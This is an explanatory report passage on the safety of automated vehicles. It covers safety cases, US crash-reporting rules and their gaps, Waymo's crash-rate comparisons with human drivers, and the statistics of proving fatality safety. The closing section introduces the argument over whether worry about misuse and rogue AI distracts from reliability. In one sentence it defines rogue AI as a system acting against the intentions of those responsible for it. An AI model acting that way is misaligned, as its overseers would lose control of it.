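UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case, a company's argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. Koopman led the drafting, and the standard was first published in 2020. It lists topics the argument must address and common mistakes to avoid, but it sets no minimum detection rate or number of test miles. It also requires companies to choose indicators that would show, once the vehicles are on the road, that a claim in the argument is false.

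*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and a physical calculation shows that 5 more lead to a crash, so the safety case has to bound the probability of 14 misses in a row. A 99% detection rate is not enough to do this unless the developer also knows how the misses cluster. *The missing link* (2021) shows why the cause of the errors matters. Position errors caused by rain can reasonably be treated as independent from frame to frame, but if the other car's surface reflects laser light badly, the error recurs in every frame. Multiplying the individual probabilities would give a badly wrong result in the second case, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the final probability alone.

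UL 4600 calls for an assessor independent of the development team, but who checks a safety case depends on the country. US federal regulation has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles without a regulator first approving a safety case. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety evidence and tests the vehicle before it can go on sale. Companies often publish the outline of a safety case and keep the evidence confidential, so outsiders can judge whether the argument is sensible but cannot check whether the evidence supports it.

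Critics also object to the safety case method itself. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they would find more problems if asked to show that it is dangerous. The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An independent adviser involved in the work did not catch the errors.

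A written argument at least gives an assessor specific claims to challenge, whereas a list of passed tests does not show what is missing. That is a good reason to require one, provided that the assessor can see the evidence and has the power to reject the argument. The company also has to recheck the affected claims before each software release, because an update like the one Waymo blames for its school-bus violations can make a sound argument wrong.

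## How are failures on public roads reported, and what do the reports leave out?

A safety case can turn out to be wrong once vehicles are in service. In the United States, regulators and the public learn about most failures from crash reports that the companies write themselves. NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

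### Who has to report, and when

The order applies to named companies (106 in 2026) that make or operate ADS vehicles or make Level 2 systems. Car owners and dealers do not have to report.

A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. Without such a window, a company could leave out crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. A crash can also be reportable if the car's braking or steering contributed to a collision between other road users, even if the car itself hit nothing.

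Beyond this, the rules are stricter for ADS than for Level 2.

| Most serious result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | Not reportable |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | Not reportable |
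| Less damage, and the vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | Not reportable |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit it | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The five days are calendar days, and they start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can be an unverified complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

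### What NHTSA relaxed in 2025

Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) say that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, but that the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted NHTSA directly about the most serious crashes. The longer deadline probably causes little loss of evidence about perception, because a vehicle's logs do not degrade in four days if the company keeps them.

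NHTSA also shortened the reporting form, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and dropped the monthly confirmation that a company had nothing to report. Companies no longer have to report Level 2 crashes in which the only serious consequence was a towed vehicle.

The change most relevant to perception concerns minor ADS crashes. Companies previously had to report all of them, but can now leave out a crash with $1,000 of damage or less if another vehicle hit theirs. Needless braking after a false detection tends to cause this kind of crash. NHTSA acknowledges that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash in which it is struck, but says reports of minor bumps rarely led to anything. Little data may be lost in practice, because even a light collision can easily cost more than $1,000 when a car is covered in sensors, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which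 represents carmakers and their suppliers, points out.

### No field for what the system detected

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as a spreadsheet. According to the agency's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each entry gives the company, the make and model, the month, the road conditions, what the vehicle collided with and whether police investigated. Other fields show how each vehicle was moving before the crash and whether any of its air bags deployed.

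NHTSA's incident report form has no field for whether or when the system detected the other road user, how it classified them, or what it predicted they would do. One field records whether an ADS or a driver-assistance system was on. It is defined in *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data from the previous version. A company can explain what its software detected only in the narrative, a free-text account of the crash.

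A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the narrative, the version of the automation system, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD). These are the three most useful fields for studying perception. Without the version, an outsider cannot tell whether crashes stopped after an update. Without the ODD field, an outsider cannot tell whether a system that crashed in fog failed in conditions it was designed for or failed to detect that it had left them.

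A company that claims information in a report is confidential has to submit a justification, and in the narrative it is supposed to bracket only the specific words it considers secret. NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so the public sees a redaction in the meantime whether or not the claim is valid.

Electrek matched one report to a fatal crash in which lorries hit a stopped Tesla on a Florida motorway. The report records that driver assistance was engaged, that the car was stationary and that someone died. Because Tesla withheld the narrative, the report doesn't show why the car had stopped, or whether the software or the driver stopped it. Under the order's definition, "engaged" can mean that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it may not have been on at impact.

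### Failures without a crash

The order covers a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian and hits her, but not one that makes the same error and passes half a metre away. It also leaves out illegal manoeuvres that do not result in a crash, so Waymo did not have to file crash reports when its vehicles drove past stopped school buses. Those cases came to light mainly through a school district's bus cameras.

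Tesla did not have to report needless braking by its cars either, since none of the incidents NHTSA investigated involved a crash. Most of the evidence was in Tesla's files, which the agency obtained only by opening an investigation.

The agency considers this limit acceptable. It describes the order as an early-warning system, one source among several, and says it can demand more information once something looks wrong. It also relies on owner complaints and news coverage. These sources work better for Level 2 cars than for driverless ones, because the driver of a Tesla that brakes for no reason may complain, while an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to notice.

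### Crashes that companies report badly or not at all

Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash in San Francisco is the best-known case of an incomplete report. Cruise told NHTSA about the initial impact with a pedestrian but left out that its car then dragged her along the street. The day after the crash, Cruise employees showed officials a video of it without mentioning the dragging. According to the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing that part.

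The omission also hid the most serious perception failure, which came after the impact. An engineer at another company who read Cruise's first report would have had no reason to check for a similar fault.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's Public Utilities Commission had already fined it $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

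Tesla, by contrast, may not have known about the missing crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla's cars mostly alerted the company to crashes in which an air bag or a similar device had fired, and only if the antenna survived and there was a mobile signal. Air bags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that US police record. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists may be the most likely to be missed, because hitting a person slows a car much less than hitting another vehicle does and often doesn't set off the air bags. Those crashes are reportable even when no air bag deploys, but Tesla may learn of one only if somebody tells it.

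In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why some of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In March 2026, the agency upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in poor visibility and noted that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes in those conditions.

Other carmakers may know even less about crashes involving their systems. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, that the NTSB investigated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB's investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit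 information about crashes.

A company that collects data well will report more crashes than one that collects it poorly, even if their cars are equally safe. NHTSA warns readers about this on its web page. Robotaxi operators have fewer gaps in their crash data because they monitor their fleets closely.

### California's reports

California has the longest public record of automated vehicle testing. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test there to report collisions within ten days and to file an annual list of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the system fails and switches off, or when the test driver has to take over for safety.

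The disengagement reports give a cause, which NHTSA's data does not. Waymo, for example, has used the category "perception discrepancy". But each company writes its own descriptions, and a short phrase does not show whether the software missed a cyclist or misplaced a kerb.

Disengagements per mile, which newspapers have often used to rank companies, are a poor measure of safety, partly because the companies decide what to count. Apple, which was then developing a self-driving car, reported 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles for 2018, or almost one per mile. Its rate fell to one every 2,005 miles (28 "important" disengagements in 56,135 miles) after July, mostly because it had narrowed its definition.

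The roads matter as well. Suppose the same software needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on motorways and every 1,000 miles in a city.

| Share of miles on motorways | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 5,300 |
| 50% | About 1,800 |
| 10% | About 1,100 |

A company could improve its disengagement figure almost fivefold by changing its routes. It could also improve the figure by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous. The measure doesn't cover driverless service, which has no test driver to disengage the system.

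In 2026, the DMV adopted rules that move away from this count and call for reports of system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck in traffic. Hard-braking reports could help identify perception failures, because a false or late detection can make a vehicle brake hard, but someone still has to establish which it was. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus can now leave an official record even if it hits nobody, as long as an officer finds out.

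### What researchers learned from 618 crash reports

Researchers have tried to extract causes from the collision reports, which contain more detail than the disengagement lists. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with the 618 reports that California had published by January 2024. They kept the 322 crashes that involved two parties and happened while the vehicle was driving itself. Their program sorted these into standard NHTSA categories that describe how the vehicles were moving before impact, and it was correct for 98.1% of the crashes.

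Three kinds of rear-end collision made up 178 of the 322 crashes (55%). The automated vehicle's rear bumper was the part most often damaged, so in most of these cases another vehicle probably hit the automated vehicle from behind. By far the most common situation was a collision with a vehicle that had already stopped, typically at a traffic light.

The reports of the rear-end collisions contained too little about the sequence of events for a causal analysis, so Li and colleagues looked only for associations with features such as lighting and parked cars. This limits the study of perception, because when a robotaxi brakes and another car hits it from behind, the cause could be an inattentive human driver, an overcautious driving policy or the false detection of an obstacle. The researchers suggest that the automated vehicles either failed to perceive the danger behind them or had no good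 way to avoid it, but the reports did not contain enough information to determine which.

They attempted a full causal analysis of only 15 crashes, all at intersections and all described in more detail. Their method, which they applied only to the human drivers, works backwards from a driver's action to the reasons for it, such as a blocked view or a wrong expectation. Nine of the 15 involved a human running a red light or a stop sign, and ten happened at night.

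Li and colleagues' method examined only the human drivers, so it could find causes only in them. The humans may well have been at fault in those nine cases, but the results do not show that human drivers cause most intersection crashes with automated vehicles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not apply the method to the automated vehicles, because the algorithms are a black box and the reports do not show how the software perceived the scene or reached its decisions. They traced causes in about 2% of the 618 reports, and could not determine what the automated vehicle had perceived in any of those cases.

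### Rules in the EU, the UK and China

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers some of the failures that the US order leaves out. It requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events to the authority that approved the vehicle, including some events without a crash, such as driving outside the ODD.

For Level 2 systems, the EU applies a United Nations regulation, R171. A clause quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) requires the manufacturer to notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the system was on in the five seconds before it. That window is much shorter than the American one, but "occurrence" is a broader term than "crash".

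The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, goes furthest on dishonest reporting. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and its senior managers can also be liable. The regulator can act when a vehicle breaks traffic law, even if it doesn't cause a crash. The Act also creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

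China's national rules for road tests, issued in 2021, come closest to filling the gap in perception data. A test vehicle must store at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or system failure, including what it perceived and how it responded. The company must report a serious crash within 24 hours and later submit an analysis of the cause. The rules do not require the authorities to publish any of this, so the Chinese public may know less about a crash than the American public would, even if Chinese officials know much more than their American counterparts.

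### The 2026 renewal

US agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies, and the approval for the Standing General Order was due to expire in March 2026. In May, NHTSA requested another three years with the order unchanged (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Most of the 14 comments it had received on the plan supported renewal, including one from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members register vehicles and license drivers. Most also asked for changes, but NHTSA declined to make any of them for now.

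Consumer Reports wants to take away most of companies' ability to withhold crash narratives, arguing that a crash on a public road should rarely be a trade secret. It also wants to close what it considers a loophole. Companies have to report only the crashes they have notice of, so a company that chooses not to collect crash data has less to report. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company with the technical means to detect crashes to look for them. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source. That is true, but the objection is about information that a company could collect and doesn't.

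The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to end Level 2 reporting because the driver remains responsible and because these systems are now so common that the order will soon cover most new cars. It argues that owners' complaints and the quarterly reports that manufacturers already file would give NHTSA enough information. But the quarterly reports are a weak substitute because they do not identify cars with Level 2 systems, and they include a death only if somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect.

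The Alliance also proposes replacing the 30-second window with Europe's five-second one for both ADS and Level 2 systems. The shorter window would exclude some perception failures. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. If a driver notices at 200 metres that the system has not reacted to a stopped lorry, takes over and still crashes, the system could have been off for more than five seconds by the time of impact. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for drivers confused about whether the system is on.

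The main argument against requiring more reporting is cost. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year at two hours each, or about $2.4 million in labour across the industry. The Alliance says this is too low, because carmakers have to check every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones. It cites about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. If each took half an hour to check, which is a guess, that would add about $1.1 million at NHTSA's average wage. The total would then be about $3.5 million a year, which is still small for an industry of this size.

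| Proposed change | Proposed by | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| End Level 2 reporting | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Saves about $1 million a year, by NHTSA's figures |
| Shorten the window to five seconds | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Some saving, no published estimate |
| Withhold fewer narratives | Consumer Reports | Probably close to zero |
| Require companies to look for crashes in their data | Consumer Reports | Unknown, and high for carmakers that need new systems |
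| Standardise definitions, categories and metrics | Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* | No published estimate |
| Report near misses or fleet mileage | Other commenters | Higher, according to NHTSA, which gives no figure |

None of the proposals that NHTSA summarises would add a field for what the system detected. Adding one would probably cost little for ADS vehicles. The agency expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. If an engineer needed two more hours per report to find the first detection, the label and the predicted path in the vehicle's log, the total would be about $1.4 million a year at NHTSA's average wage. Companies would object that such details reveal how their software works, and an end-to-end system may have no label or predicted path to report. But Uber's log from Tempe contained all three, and a ten-line table was enough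 to show what had gone wrong.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and says the public could then comment on its scope as well as its paperwork.

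## What do crash rates show about perception?

Calculating a fleet's crash rate requires its mileage as well as its crash reports. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so a company with many crashes may just have many cars on the road. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and nearly all the evidence on how often driverless vehicles crash comes from its fleet.

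### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano have published two peer-reviewed comparisons of the company's cars with human drivers. Waymo funded both. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

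Waymo's newest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

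| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
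| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90 to almost 100% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes occur at random and that the human benchmark is exactly right, so they reflect chance variation but not error from a badly chosen benchmark. The serious-injury count may rise because Waymo includes a crash in it only after receiving the police report, and some reports arrive late.

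### Checks by insurers

The most independent study comes from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The reduction is 68% (interval about 60 to 76%, on the same assumptions as above).

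IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on few crashes. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes and weight the city's districts differently, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable to police could explain the low IIHS figure. The choice of benchmark affects the San Francisco result more than chance does.

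The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The bodily-injury result is based on just two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

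These studies do not independently confirm each other, because they cover the same fleet and many of the same miles, and all use Waymo's own mileage figures. IIHS also had to rely on crash descriptions that Waymo wrote. The insurance study is a useful check on those descriptions, since the people making claims are usually the other parties in the crash and have a strong reason to report it.

### What the crash types suggest about perception

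A crash rate measures the whole service, including the car's speed, planning, map and remote assistants, so a cautious car with mediocre perception could have the same rate as a fast car with excellent perception. The types of crash are more informative about perception than the rate is.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which suggests that the cars do not often fail to detect stopped vehicles. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than usual, which suggests that false detections do not often make the cars brake hard. Waymo's low rates of single-vehicle and pedestrian crashes also suggest that its cars seldom injure anyone by failing to detect a fixed object or a person.

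Automated driving systems may still miss things without injuring anyone. None of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains caused an injury, so the injury figures exclude them. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a cyclist swerving to avoid it and falling. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out some of the harm a perception error can cause.

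*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate. This required no mileage data, so it could include every company that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Without the dominant operator, the figure was 14 per 100, with a plausible range of 0 to 45.

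A language model sorted the crashes by type from the companies' descriptions, and it agreed with NHTSA's structured data only 74% of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, though, its errors made the difference between driverless vehicles and human drivers look smaller than it was. Waymo accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results provide little evidence about other companies.

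Jang cites a 2024 study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but crashes at dawn and dusk were 5.25 times as frequent for them. A perception problem is plausible because low sun and fading light are hard for cameras. However, the study mixed Level 2 cars with driverless ones, and the Level 2 cars may be responsible for the result. Waymo's data cannot resolve this, because its human mileage figures are annual averages that don't distinguish day from night.

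### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

For other companies, even a rough comparison is impossible because their mileage is missing. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox. Human drivers would have that many in about 2.5 million miles, so Zoox did better than human drivers only if it drove farther than that.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated the missing miles by scaling up Waymo's 170 million, which gave a total of about 300 million for all US companies by the end of 2025. It used two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of its crash reports. Separately, these give totals of about 350 million and 250 million miles. The second estimate can't be used to compare companies' crash rates, because it assumes those rates are equal.

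It used two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The first gives an industry total of about 350 million miles, and the second gives about 250 million. The second estimate also can't be used to compare companies' crash rates, because it is based on the assumption that they all crash equally often.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied, and at first kept an employee in each car. It publishes crash rates for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but those rates measure a Level 2 system and its driver together. Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai also have large driverless fleets, but no independent study seems to have compared those fleets with human drivers in the same cities.

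### Is the human benchmark fair?

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records, and Waymo corrects for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, and the number of crashes avoided would fall more sharply, from 841 to about 510. Waymo's public claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries is therefore more certain than the estimate supports. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or air bag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

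A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes. US police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022 but only 1.9 crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure can make the fleet look much worse than it is.

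The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA argues that this makes the benchmark too easy to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars change the existing level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a hypothetical case where impaired or distracted people drove 10% of the miles and had half the crashes, everyone else would crash at 56% of the average rate. Waymo's 82% reduction would then be about 68% compared with those drivers.

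Weather is harder to allow for, because Waymo can suspend service when streets flood, while many people keep driving and some of them crash. Suspending service is a sensible way to avoid a hazard that perception handles badly, but part of the reduction may then come from not driving at those times.

Waymo's software also changed many times over the 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply that its cars drove about 51 million miles in the latest quarter and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The newer software may be better, but chance could explain a difference of this size. A release used for only a few million miles has too few crashes to judge.

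The results may not apply in new places either. Waymo now serves more than ten cities, but the comparison covers five, none with much snow. It also excludes motorways, where a car has to detect a stopped vehicle or a lane closure from much farther away.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive a long way without one. If deaths occur at random,

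chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles).

To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance has to be no more than 5% at the human death rate. The fleet therefore needs to drive

miles = 3.0 ÷ human death rate

without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles.

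The human rate has changed since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, which would require only 224 million miles, because a worse human record is easier to match. NHTSA estimates 1.20 for 2024, which requires 250 million miles, and its early estimate for the first half of 2025 is 1.06, which requires 283 million. Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed the requirement for 2024 but not the one for early 2025.

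But the formula applies only if nobody has died, and at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. Neither death suggests a perception failure. Leaving them out would still bias the comparison, unless someone also left out deaths in crashes involving blameless human drivers.

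| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed at a human rate of 1.20 (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 1 | 395 |
| 2 | 525 |
| 3 | 646 |

With two deaths, Waymo is about halfway to the 525 million miles it needs. At 51 million miles a quarter, it would get there in the autumn of 2027 if there were no more deaths. The table's comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because it counts every death involving the fleet's cars against Waymo, while the national rate counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so a proper comparison needs a rate for city streets.

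A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would still have a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in its first 250 million miles. Smaller improvements take far more driving to prove, about 5 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer, by Kalra and Paddock's method.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths, and does not report them separately. It instead cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is only as convincing as the simulation's model of perception errors. Waymo's 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, are better evidence, although a fleet could in principle reduce serious injuries more than deaths.

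### A rare hazard inside a good average

Suppose a car meets an unusual hazard, such as a person lying in the road at night, once per million miles, and human drivers injure the person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The table shows what would happen to a fleet with Waymo's overall injury rate if it handled this one hazard badly. It assumes 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace.

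| Encounters in which the fleet injures someone | Extra injury crashes a year | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.68 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Half | 100 | 1.17 | 69% |
| All | 200 | 1.67 | 56% |

If the fleet hit 1 in 10 such people, it would be a hundred times worse than human drivers at this hazard, but its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall by only two percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Even if it hit every such person, it would still have fewer than half as many injury crashes as human drivers. Failures that are illegal but injure nobody, as when Waymos passed stopped school buses, do not change the injury rate.

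The company itself could notice the problem much sooner. If the fleet fails in 1 of 10 encounters, it has a 95% chance of at least one failure within 28 encounters, or 28 million miles. Waymo drives that far in about seven weeks. A company that drives a million miles a year would need 28 years, so a small fleet's clean record is very weak evidence that it can handle rare hazards.

### Should the average decide?

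Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026), he objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. On this view, the total number of people killed or injured is what matters, whether a drunk driver hit them or a robotaxi failed to detect them.

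Waymo's figures imply that a fleet driving 200 million miles a year avoids about 620 injury crashes. Suppose the fleet also faces the hazard above and fails 1 time in 10. Taking every car off the road for a month to fix the fault would prevent one or two injuries but allow about 50 injury crashes that the fleet would have avoided, if people drove the same miles instead. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that introducing automated vehicles when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. That result holds only if early crashes don't turn the public against the technology.

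The opposing argument is that a good average does not excuse a particular failure that the company could have foreseen. A surgeon with excellent results still has to answer for operating on the wrong leg. The people who benefit may also not be the people who are harmed. If a fleet prevents hundreds of injuries to people in cars but is worse than human drivers at detecting wheelchair users, those users bear an added risk they never agreed to for everyone else's benefit. Because a company can correct a software fault across its whole fleet, it has little excuse for leaving a known one in place.

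In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving accepted part of each argument. It said that automated vehicles should be approved only if they reduce harm overall, but also that protecting individuals takes precedence over utilitarian calculations.

In practice the two arguments conflict less often than this suggests, because a company can often avoid the hazard without stopping its whole service. In the example, the fault causes 20 injury crashes a year and the service prevents 620, so a restriction that eliminates those 20 crashes reduces total injuries if it cuts the fleet's miles by less than about 3%. Keeping cars away from schools for an hour or two a day might meet that test, but suspending all night-time driving because a person could be lying in any road would not, so the two arguments conflict in that case.

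The average crash rate is a good reason not to ground a fleet like Waymo's, but it does little to justify refusing a narrow restriction unless the company can show that the restriction would reduce safety overall. Waymo has not published the figures needed to show this for the school buses.

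## Does concern about misuse or rogue AI take attention and money from reliability?

Failing to detect a pedestrian and illegally passing a school bus are ordinary engineering failures. Much of the public argument about AI concerns two other dangers, misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and rogue AI, in which a system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it. The distraction claim is that concern about these dangers takes attention or money away from present failures, such as cars' unreliable detection of what is on the road.

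### The distraction claim

In the New York Times column *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, Angwin (2023) applied the claim to self-driving cars. She wrote that many regulators "remain distracted" by far-fetched disaster scenarios, and pointed to the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to hold. She quoted Heidy Khlaaf, a software safety engineer, who called theories of AI doom "a distraction tactic". Angwin wanted experts in each field to test the AI used there, starting with vision and driving tests for autonomous cars.

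Missy Cummings, an engineer who joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021, drew general lessons about AI from self-driving cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, that neural networks fail in ways nobody predicts, and that they cannot detect when they have too little information. One of her examples is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected lidar data that showed the rear's correct position.

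Cummings complained that industry and "Chicken Littles", who claim that machines can already outsmart humans, had too much influence on the debate about regulation. But she blamed the lack of regulation on industry pressure and a shortage of officials who understand the technology, so her article only partly supports the claim that concern about misuse or rogue AI distracts from reliability.

Others have made the claim about AI in general, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A UK House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

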